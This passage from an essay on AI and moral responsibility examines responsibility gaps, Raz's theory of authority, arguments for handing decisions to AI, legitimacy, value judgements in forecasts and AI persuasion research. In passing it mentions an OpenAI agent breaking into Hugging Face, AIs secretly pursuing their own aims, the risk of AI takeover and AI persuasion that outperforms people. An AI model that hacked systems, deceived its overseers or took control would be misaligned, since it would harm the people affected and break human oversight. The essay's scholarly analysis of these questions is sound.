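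Danaher has a point, and it would be callous to insist that the doctor suffer just so that the records show who was responsible. But her distress also makes her more likely than a machine to go to the hospital's managers and demand another ventilator. And some people hold office so that someone will make such choices in public. If the health authority's board delegated every choice between old and young patients, its members would be spared distress, but the public would lose the chance to argue with them about those choices.

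### Blame is only one of four gaps

Most of these replies concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the responsibility gap is really at least four connected problems with different causes:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a wrong. For example, a partly automated car crashes. The driver, the manufacturer and the software companies all contributed to it, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it individually.
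- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, because she relied on a program whose workings are opaque to her and largely to its designers.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies. Some US states bought software from private contractors to help decide who received welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes.
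- In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The manager of an IT company may sincerely believe that protecting users' privacy isn't her job.

These problems all predate AI. Large organisations have long produced harms to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody deserves much blame. But AI adds contributors and makes it harder to see what each one did.

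These distinctions show the limits of some of the replies. A court could find the manufacturer of the diagnostic program negligent, and the patient would still not know why the doctor thought he was ill. Danaher's machine might spare the doctor her guilt, but the dead patient's family could still ask why the ventilator went to someone else. Moral accountability, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense, is close to answerability, and neither liability nor a volunteer's apology provides it. They propose addressing all four gaps together, because addressing one often requires attention to the others. They would design whole systems of people and machines for meaningful human control, so that the people involved understand enough to explain themselves and know what is expected.

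### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made a religious version of the objection in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

Leo XIV writes that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design AI systems to those who "rely on them for concrete decisions" (Religion News Service, *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity*, 2026). The article also reports that he wants human beings to remain responsible for lethal action and wants decisions in war to be traceable. He also worries that handing decisions to machines may "weaken personal creativity and judgment" in the people who delegate them.

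According to the encyclical, human dignity comes from the mere fact that a person exists and "does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position in life". If that is right, a machine's superior ability doesn't by itself entitle it to take over a person's moral role.

Matthias thought learning machines make the responsibility gap unavoidable unless moral practice and law change. Leo seems to think people can prevent it by deciding beforehand who is responsible for what. He doesn't want people to renounce the technology, so he stops short of Sparrow's conclusion.

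However, defining someone's responsibility doesn't give them the knowledge or control that responsibility requires. A company could comply by writing a name next to each stage of a project. If something went wrong, the person named might become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little real control over.

### Somebody to name, but nobody who judged

Even a person with real control may not have exercised any judgement. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a firm that trains an AI system on its old hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". A recruiter receives a ranked list and can overrule it whenever she likes. If a rejected applicant complains, the firm can say who signed the decision. But the recruiter never considered what makes someone a good employee, because the ranking already applied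 a standard taken from the old records.

Walton calls it an "attributive gap" when people can't trace an outcome to anyone. The recruiter's case has an "answerability gap" instead, because people can trace the outcome to someone, but that person never judged the values on which the decision depended. He thinks meaningful human control can close the attributive gap but not the answerability gap.

That is a little unfair to the tracing condition, which requires somebody who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, not just a name on a form. The recruiter might satisfy it. Suppose she knows how often the system's predictions are wrong and which applicants it tends to underrate, and accepts responsibility for using it. She might still never have asked whether past performance reviews are a good measure of merit. The condition would then be met, but an applicant who asked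 why the firm wanted the kind of people the system favours would get no real answer.

Walton calls his remedy authorship. Somebody has to exercise judgement about what the system is for, what standard its results must meet, whether they meet it, whether to act on them, and what final form the decision takes. He expects people to skip this more often as systems get better. A fluent system makes its results look finished, and a reliable one gives people good evidence that they needn't check.

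If every decision-maker had to judge all of these things afresh, hardly anyone would be answerable for anything. A judge applies statutes she didn't write, and may think some of them foolish. But she can point to the legislature, whose members debated the statutes and can defend them. Walton allows for this, since he accepts that an institution can be the author and can settle a question in advance. In the hiring case, though, perhaps nobody settled the question. If the firm's directors had discussed what they wanted in an employee and chosen the system's target accordingly, the recruiter could refer the applicant to them, as the headteacher in the curry case could refer a parent to the bursar.

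### A passenger, a minister and an official

According to the pilot analogy, people can leave the analysis to a more capable expert as long as they still decide the purpose. Whether this is also enough to make them answerable depends on what others may reasonably ask them and on who else can answer.

A passenger can explain why she wanted to go to Lisbon, and the pilot can explain why the plane took a long route round a storm. Nobody expects her to explain the route. She only has to answer for the purpose of the trip, partly because the pilot is answerable for everything else.

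A minister who relies on civil servants has more to explain. Suppose she approves a flood-defence plan, and the river floods a street just beyond the end of the new wall. A resident asks why the wall stopped there. Saying that she wanted to protect the town wouldn't answer the question, because the resident lives there too. But an engineer in the ministry can explain that extending the wall would have used up the money for protecting 200 homes elsewhere. If the minister considered this before she approved the plan, it is her reason too. If she didn't, she is accountable in parliament for a choice she didn't really make, but at least somebody in the ministry made it and can defend it.

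Suppose a stroke patient in one of the health authority's rural districts dies waiting for an ambulance, and his widow asks a board member why the district had so few. The board member has good reasons of her own for the authority's purpose and for trusting the system, much as an anaesthetist has good reasons to use a drug that nobody fully understands.

But the widow asked about the ambulances, and for an answer the board member can turn only to the system, whose explanation she may be unable to check. The minister could have turned to her engineer. The board member also has no colleague who weighed the ambulances against the other services and will stand by the result. Sparrow noticed an early form of this problem in fighter aircraft whose computers interpret radar data and mark targets as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on judgements that no person made.

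Still, a reason does not have to start in a human mind. A student who follows a proof understands why the theorem is true even though somebody else discovered the proof. In the same way, a board member can adopt a reason that the system found, provided she understands it, has checked what she can and is willing to defend it. A system that set out the choices clearly might even leave her more answerable than a minister who gets a vague, last-minute summary from civil servants.

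Owning the purpose therefore lets the board member answer for what the authority was trying to do, but it isn't enough to answer the widow if the shortage of ambulances came from a trade-off, such as letting rural patients wait longer so that a city hospital could treat more people. She can answer for that without understanding the forecasts, but only if the board saw the trade-off before it voted and she can tell the widow why she thought it was right.

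## The case for handing decisions to the more capable system

People who hold the fifth position think human control is valuable only when it leads to better decisions. If a system decides better than the people in charge of it, they argue, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. The stroke patient's widow might wish that a person had thought harder about her district. But suppose the board had drawn up the budget itself and placed the ambulances less well, so that three more patients died. The board could have given the families its own reasons, but these would probably have been little comfort.

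### Raz's service conception of authority

The best philosophical support for this position comes from a theory about governments. In 1970 Robert Paul Wolff argued that rational people have a duty to always act on their own moral judgement, so they can never have a duty to obey anyone. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disagreed. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and defends his earlier answer, the service conception of authority. It holds that authority is justified when it serves the people who follow it.

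The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the theory in detail. The theory's main claim, the normal justification thesis, concerns the reasons a person has regardless of what anyone tells them to do. Somebody has authority over that person if the person would probably comply better with those reasons by following directives than by trying to work out what the reasons require. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to hospitals and roads, and a good tax authority helps them do so by setting the amounts.

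Raz also holds that a directive replaces the reasons it is based on rather than adding to them. If the AI system has already weighed the city's needs against the villages', a board that weighs them again before deciding whether to follow the ranking reintroduces its own mistakes. Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case. Raz replies that people should look out for clear exceptions without re-examining every case. The board could reject a budget with no money for ambulances without checking every line of the other budgets.

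This authority covers only the people who would do better by following the directives, and only the matters on which they would. Raz therefore doubts that states have all the authority they claim. Similarly, it might be right to follow the system on ambulances but not on how to run an operating theatre.

Raz's theory also makes an exception for matters on which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Government psychologists might be able to direct a man to better friends than he would choose, but he should still choose his own. Placing ambulances doesn't seem to be such a matter, but deciding how much a year of a child's life counts against a year of an old person's might be. Supporters and opponents of human control could both accept Raz's theory and disagree only about how much the exception covers.

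Other critics think the theory implies that some people have authority when they don't. Stephen Darwall points out that a client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, yet the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey. In an example Christiano adapts, George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would run it worse than anyone else. Following their orders is the best way for him to slow production, but the Nazis surely don't have legitimate authority over him.

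A supporter of delegation can accept both examples. They need not think a budgeting program has a right to be obeyed, only that the board does better by following it. But the board still has to find out whether it does. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) reads Raz as requiring people to judge an authority's track record, but not to understand its reasoning. That suits an opaque system, but on Rost's reading people must be able to judge the record independently, which gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

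### Handing over purposes as well

Raz's theory starts from reasons that people already have. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) proposes letting AI systems work out what those reasons are, and argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

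According to the essay, AIs will probably be better than people in virtue, competence and speed. Human beings evolved through a process that had no moral aims, but developers can build AIs with moral aims and may be able to make them as compassionate and honest as the developers like. Greater intelligence would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space or stopping small groups from using future weapons. If technology advances very fast, people may not be able to make these decisions in time.

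Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing aims of their own, from their conduct when they could misbehave or from research into their inner workings;
- philosophical aptitude: they are interested in finding moral truths, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold;
- no lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values, and don't fix their present ones in place;
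- coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which the essay thinks isn't yet true of current models;
- intelligence: they are able enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before they take on most of them;
- testing: they have done well at something less important, such as running a company, and people have then made high-stakes decisions in consultation with them for a while.

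These conditions are stricter than the essay's title suggests, and they need to be, because the essay gives only weak evidence that AIs are virtuous. Bentham's Bulldog writes that AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people, but a system's good manners in conversation don't show how it will behave when it has power. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face weeks after the essay appeared.

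The pilot analogy does not support this proposal, because Bentham's Bulldog would delegate the choice of purposes as well as means. On this view, a pilot who knew that her passengers would be better off in Porto could be right to take them there instead of to the destination they chose, at least if she had met the six conditions.

The argument for going this far is that people's purposes may be badly wrong. Nearly every past society oppressed some group or tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no mistake that serious. Bentham's Bulldog suggests we may be making one about wild animals, whose suffering most people have never thought about. An AI that faithfully carried out human purposes would carry out these mistakes too. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AIs to pursue moral truths if there are any, and otherwise wants a compromise between the theories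 people would hold after careful reflection, with each theory getting votes in proportion to its supporters.

It is hard to see how anyone would know that an AI had found a moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog would first test whether the AI was good at philosophy, perhaps by surveying professional philosophers, and then ask it. But philosophers disagree about many of the questions they would be judging it on. The board can check a surprising forecast by waiting and counting the deaths, but the philosophers would have no similar way to check a surprising moral conclusion, so they couldn't easily tell an insight from a mistake. The case for letting an AI set goals is therefore weaker than the case for letting it do the analysis, even if it is better than people at both.

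### Replies on disenfranchisement

The essay considers the objection that handoff would take away people's say in how they live. It replies, in part, that the status quo might disenfranchise far more beings. If conscious digital minds are possible, they could eventually far outnumber humans, and humans might ignore their interests. Giving them political rights would make them the majority of voters, so handoff could come about through an ordinary extension of the vote.

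That argument depends on the systems having interests of their own, and it would support giving them votes even if they decided no better than people do. It does not justify giving control of a health budget to a program that has no interests.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. People who care mostly about events near home would lose little. The compromise would protect the choices that Raz's proviso might cover, but it would leave the health authority's decisions with humans.

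The remaining reply is that democratic participation may be valuable only for its results. Children can't vote, citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments doctors develop. The comparison with representatives is the most useful, but voters can remove a representative at the next election, whereas a complete handoff may be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to include some legal process for humans to take back control.

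The essay argues against a human veto as a safer compromise, because giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his play. Suppose the board and the system disagree about 20 hospital closures, and the system is right about 15 of them. If the board always overrules the system, it will make 15 mistakes, where the system would have made five. Experiments are needed to test whether human reviewers can pick out those five without overruling many of the system's correct decisions.

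### The child king and his vizier

People often give up decisions without announcing it. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, imagines a committee that is formally in charge of a very capable AI. The AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members came to agree.

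The group's draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls this a decision-handoff, where AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. It compares the humans to a child king whose word is law but who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. To predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes, an outsider should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

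The health authority could apply the same test by asking someone who has interviewed the board and someone who has studied the system to predict next year's closures. If only the person who studied the system does well, the board has probably handed over the decision. But if both do well, the system may simply be following the board's wishes. The revealing cases are those where the board's initial preferences differ from the system's recommendations.

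Trust-handoff, by contrast, happens when people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on them not to. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code has handed over some trust if the AI could hide security flaws she wouldn't notice, even if she makes all the design decisions herself.

It can also be reasonable to trust someone but not to hand decisions over to them. The draft gives the example of a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate is completely honest and would always obey the board, but is much more willing to take risks than its members are. The board could trust this candidate and still be wise to hire someone else.

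It is also hard to tell who deserves trust. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk) quotes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and a dishonest applicant can do as well in interviews and work trials as an honest one. The page argues that people will give most decisions to AI because it is more competent, and will lose control of the future as a result. It also gives the counterargument that owning software far more capable than themselves hasn't generally made people powerless.

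The AI Futures Project expects most people in charge of powerful AIs to trust them too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. The group predicts that these people will let AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves while the risks still outweigh the benefits, yet keep a human in the loop elsewhere long after that person has mostly become an obstacle. The world would then risk an AI takeover while getting little of the help AIs could give. The group isn't confident of this, partly because the charity example suggests that people could be right to trust AIs for some time before letting them decide.

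One reader of the draft objected that its terms are too vague to support a prediction about when trust-handoff will happen, because without a clear line nobody could show that the prediction was wrong. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody would normally call that trust-handoff from the shareholders. The authors also hope that AIs watching one another might make trust-handoff unnecessary, but they describe a very similar arrangement as a form of it. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, what checks exist and whether power lies with one AI or many. The authors admitted they were somewhat dissatisfied with their terms and asked for alternatives.

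The objection is stronger against trust-handoff than against decision-handoff, because decision-handoff at least suggests something to measure. Another reader pointed out that a president could make every decision himself but base them all on an AI's briefings, so even decision-handoff is hard to define precisely.

### The objection from legitimacy

Patients have to live with the system's budget, however good it is, and most of them never agreed to let a machine draw it up. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they should be the boss.

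John Danaher applies this thought to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy*, where "algocracy" means a system of government that algorithms organise and structure. He argues that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results improve.

Danaher wants to take both results and procedure into account. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. But a respectful process that regularly led to disaster would be perfectly legitimate if only the procedure mattered.

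Danaher considers how much taxpayers must understand about an algorithm that chooses whose taxes to investigate. He thinks that to treat them as equals, the state must let them examine and criticise the factors the algorithm uses, though not every detail of how it works. In his view, it isn't enough for them to know that the algorithm picks out likely evaders and does so more accurately than officials.

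Danaher acknowledges that resisting such systems has drawbacks. Algorithms can help understaffed agencies collect taxes that pay for public services, and careful designers may be able to make algorithms less biased than officials. He rejects simply blocking these systems, but doubts that any single way of keeping people involved would preserve legitimacy.

The philosopher Seth Lazar sets a more achievable standard. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that good aims aren't enough to justify power over others. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern have a right to their power and are using it properly. The powerful therefore owe the community as a whole an explanation of their decisions. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), this means showing that a system's training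 data are suitable evidence, that its process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

On Lazar's view, the health authority might be able to use an opaque system. It could publish the priorities it set, the data the system used and the results of independent tests, and let journalists and patients' groups look for faults. This might not give the widow the answer she wanted about her husband's district. But it would let the public judge whether the authority was using the system properly, and remove the people responsible if it wasn't.

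Rost draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if that person never does. On this view, a perfectly benevolent AI government would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest what it did. Legislatures can delegate to central banks because they can monitor the banks and take the power back. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some problems of delegating to a superintelligent system, but not the problem of domination, which he thinks needs new political theory.

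### Replies, and what would change people's minds

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or the rulers' duties. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so the standards for human rulers may apply to them with less force. Even if that is true, the board that chose to use the system still has duties to the patients.

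Bentham's Bulldog replies more directly that if participation matters only for its results, it gives no reason to forgo the lives saved, and that even if it matters in itself, it may not matter enough to outweigh them. This argument is strong when the difference in lives saved is large, since few people would let thousands die to keep a better chance of arguing with the health authority. It is much weaker when the difference is small or uncertain, as it usually will be at first.

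A randomized trial could narrow the disagreement. In ten of 20 health authorities, chosen at random, the system's budget would take effect automatically. In the other ten, the board would see the same forecasts and decide for itself. Independent statisticians would then count the avoidable deaths. If the numbers were about the same, human control would not have measurably increased deaths, and supporters of handoff would have lost their main argument for this kind of decision. If the boards' regions had 400 more deaths a year, supporters of human control would have to explain why it was worth that many lives.

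The trial could also test Danaher's claim about understanding. Researchers could plant errors in some draft budgets and see whether patients' groups found them before they did harm. If the groups usually succeeded, people could contest an opaque system better than he fears. If they hardly ever did, the authority's published explanations would be worth much less than Lazar's argument requires.

However, somebody has to choose what the statisticians count. A system free to set its own goals might produce more avoidable deaths because it gave more weight to something else, such as animal suffering. The count would show how many more people had died as a result, but not whether the system was right to make that choice.

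## Can purposes be separated from analysis?

Purposes are hard to separate from analysis. They are vague until someone specifies them, analysis contains value judgements, and people often learn what they want only by seeing what they would have to give up to get it. The pilot analogy depends on this separation, since a passenger chooses her destination before the pilot works out the route. If the analogy holds for the health authority, its board can settle the purpose and leave only factual questions to the AI system. Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts depends on much the same separation.

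### Filling in a purpose

The board wants people to live longer, healthier lives without any district losing its emergency care. Suppose the system proposes replacing a small town's emergency department with an extra ambulance and a nurse-led clinic that closes at 10 p.m. Board members could disagree about whether the town would lose its emergency care, and they couldn't resolve the disagreement by consulting the statement of purpose.

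The philosopher Henry Richardson calls the missing step specification. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he describes it as narrowing an aim by adding details about who should do what, where, when, how and for whom. The board could specify emergency care as having a doctor within 30 minutes of every home or an ambulance within 15, which would lead to different budgets. Medical knowledge helps with the choice, but each option partly reflects a view about what the board owes the town.

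Richardson's book *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) applies this idea to government. Legislatures often tell agencies to pursue vague aims, and officials have to decide what those aims mean in practice. Richardson concludes that officials can't avoid helping to set the ends of policy, and that the public should help set them too.

The board could try writing a longer statement. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think an AI system might allocate health resources more fairly and efficiently than people can. But they point out that people would have to specify its goals clearly, despite being confused and conflicted about their own ideals. The board may have been able to agree on a purpose only because the wording was vague.

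A more capable system can also find options that people's existing concepts don't cover. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the nests, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, a council of humans can't agree on what the ants would want if they understood physics.

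Conitzer writes about AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants. The budgeting system is nothing like that. The board can easily understand a clinic that closes at ten, but it didn't think of one when it wrote its purpose.

### Value judgements inside the forecasts

Even if the board specified its purpose completely, the analysis would still contain value judgements. Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting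 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This works well for some of the health budget. Suppose the system forecasts that ten ambulances will be enough for a district on 90% of nights, and thirteen on 99%. If it gives the board both figures, the board can decide whether three more ambulances are worth the money. If it reports only that the district needs ten, it has already treated a shortage on one night in ten as acceptable.

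Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Heather Douglas shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also make such choices when they record their data, before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her examples, three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous may cause needless regulation, and counting them as healthy may leave people exposed to dioxin.

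Developers make similar choices when they train a forecasting system. A common method penalises a forecast that is 20 emergency calls too high as much as one that is 20 too low. But a high forecast wastes some money, while a low one leaves patients waiting. A developer who uses this method because it is standard treats those harms as equal, probably without considering what the errors mean for an ambulance service.

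Douglas thinks that values can help settle how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a result is never evidence for it. So an analysis can depend on values and still be honest. The question for the pilot analogy is whether those values are the board's or someone else's.

### Who sets the discount rate

Suppose the authority can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A saves 1,000 life-years now, and Programme B saves 1,600 fifteen years from now. A life-year is one extra year of life for one person. Analysts usually compare such benefits by discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than immediate ones. At an annual discount rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*.

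At a discount rate of 1.5%, programme B is worth 1,600 ÷ 1.015^15, or about 1,280 life-years, which is more than the other programme. At 3.5% it is worth 1,600 ÷ 1.035^15, or about 955, which is less. The two programmes tie at about 3.2%. The medical forecasts are the same at every rate, so whoever sets the rate decides which programme the region gets.

Both rates are realistic. British Treasury guidance has long recommended 3.5% for most public spending and 1.5% for effects on health, while NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, has normally used 3.5% for both costs and health effects. The Treasury's 3.5% combined 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe with 2% for economic growth, on the theory that an extra pound matters less to people once they are richer. The health rate leaves out the 2% because an extra year of life doesn't matter less to a richer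 person. A common argument for using the same rate for both is that if analysts discount money faster than health, almost any programme looks better value the longer the authority postpones it.

Economists can explain these arguments to the board and estimate future growth, but they can't find out from the data how much less a life-year should count merely because it comes later. The board may also never learn that there was a choice. If members read in their summary that programme A "delivers more health", they could easily believe that it saves more life-years, when it saves 600 fewer.

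The rate matters only when the programmes are fairly close. If programme B saved 3,000 life-years, it would come out ahead at every rate below about 7.6%, and the board could leave the choice of rate to the economists.

### Learning what one wants

People rarely have a complete list of priorities to give an expert. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials choose their values and policies together, because they learn how much they value one thing relative to another only when they face particular options.

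For example, the board first insists that every emergency department stay open. The system then estimates that the smallest one costs £6 million a year, and that the same money would prevent 40 deaths elsewhere. Some members change their minds, while others find that they care about the town even more than they had thought. Both groups were sincere when they agreed on the original purpose, but nobody had yet asked them to weigh this department against 40 lives.

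This means that the board can't state its purpose once and wait for a budget. It has to see provisional results, reconsider its purpose, and run the system again, perhaps several times. That doesn't refute the pilot analogy, because a passenger who learns that the flight to Lisbon costs three times as much as the one to Porto may decide to go to Porto without the airline having chosen for her.

The passenger can also compare fares without relying on the pilot, whereas the board learned how many deaths to expect from keeping its emergency department open from the same system that recommends closing it. If the true figure is four deaths rather than 40, the members who changed their minds have given up something they wanted because of a mistake.

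### Giving the choices back

A defender of the pilot analogy can accept all of this and reply that the value judgements should go back to the board. The system could list its assumptions, show which ones affect the ranking, and ask the board about those. Rather than ask for a discount rate, it could ask whether the board would give up 1,000 life-years now to gain 1,600 in fifteen years, which members can answer without having studied economics.

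This is a good reply, and AI systems may make it easier to act on. Human planners have always left value judgements in their spreadsheets, and they rarely had time to redo a budget for each alternative. A program could produce the budget under 50 discount rates in an afternoon.

But there may be hundreds of such choices. If there are 300, spending ten minutes on each would take the board 50 hours, and it has only a week, in which its members also have other jobs. The board also can't safely consider the choices one at a time, because an assumption that makes no difference by itself may change the ranking when combined with another. For example, the discount rate may matter only if the board has also decided to count a year of life equally at every age. Ten yes-or-no choices already produce 1,024 combinations.

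The board could save time by settling general policies before the analysis starts, such as one discount rate for every programme and one rule about age. It could then compare four or five complete budgets, each built on different priorities, instead of answering 300 separate questions. It would still have to accept defaults for most of the small choices, so the authority should publish those defaults so that patients' groups and journalists can challenge them.

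A system can leave a choice off its list by treating it as technical, as the developer did with the penalty for wrong forecasts. The authority would therefore need people outside the system, and preferably outside the company that made it, to look for assumptions the list omits. They should also check how the system words its questions, since the framing effects that worried Ivanković apply to questions about values as much as to plans.

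After all this, the board would still be delegating some of its purpose. That seems acceptable for minor matters. People who commission a house usually let the architect choose the door handles and still regard the house as the one they wanted. They would feel differently if the architect had left out a bedroom to make room for a bigger staircase. The board needs to see the choices its members would object to if they noticed them, but the system can only guess which those are.

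Giving choices back also works only if people can understand them. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans are allowed to advise ants but not to act for them. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. If people insist on deciding everything that involves their values, they may have to forgo some options that they would have been glad of but can't understand.

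### How advice becomes a decision

A person can make every decision and still have little influence on the result. A reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* imagined a president who decides everything from an AI system's briefings. The reader suggested calling this "epistemic handoff" and thought it felt a lot like a disguised decision-handoff.

The two health programmes show how this could happen. The board is free to vote for either, and nobody pressures it. But it will probably choose programme A if its briefing uses a rate of 3.5%, and B if the briefing uses 1.5%. To test for this, the authority could have two independent teams write accurate briefings on the same question, then give each briefing to half the members. If the members mostly vote according to which briefing they read, the people or systems that write the briefings have much of the board's power.

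Presidents and ministers have always depended on briefings, but they usually also hear from rival advisers, newspapers and angry constituents. Epistemic handoff becomes much more serious when all of these sources get their analysis from the same AI system.

Under European law, advice can already amount to a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the problem in its SCHUFA judgment (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

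With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it only gave advice. The court held that producing the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

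The court's reasoning also bears on who can explain the result. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman couldn't have demanded that SCHUFA explain the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She couldn't have got an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally don't have that information. Treating the score as preparation for the bank's decision would therefore have left a gap in her protection. The health authority's board is in much the same position as the bank when it votes for a ranking it can't explain.

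The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. Article 22 also doesn't apply to a regional budget, because a budget is not a decision about an individual. But the test is useful well beyond credit, because it depends on how much people rely on a piece of advice, not on what they call it.

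The test is harder to apply when the system's advice is good. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because its staff never look at anything else, or because they examine each case and find that the score was right. The court didn't have to distinguish between these explanations because it relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do, as a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out. For the health authority, someone would have to check what the board examined before it voted. People will rely more on a well-founded ranking than on a poor one, so as the system's advice improves, it will more often amount to a decision.

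The rule itself may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package of data-protection changes, and talks will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times.

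### Whether the purposes stay people's own

So far the board's values have changed only when it learned something relevant. A system that talks with its users might also change what they want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems do this when instructed to persuade. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

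In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

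The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved views by 4.1 points more. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

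The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

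That last finding matters most for the board. Changing one's mind after learning what an emergency department costs is part of working out what one wants, but it is much harder to defend a change caused by a large number of claims, true or not. Limiting the length of the system's briefings might help, and so might checking its claims independently. But shorter briefings wouldn't remove the influence, because even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

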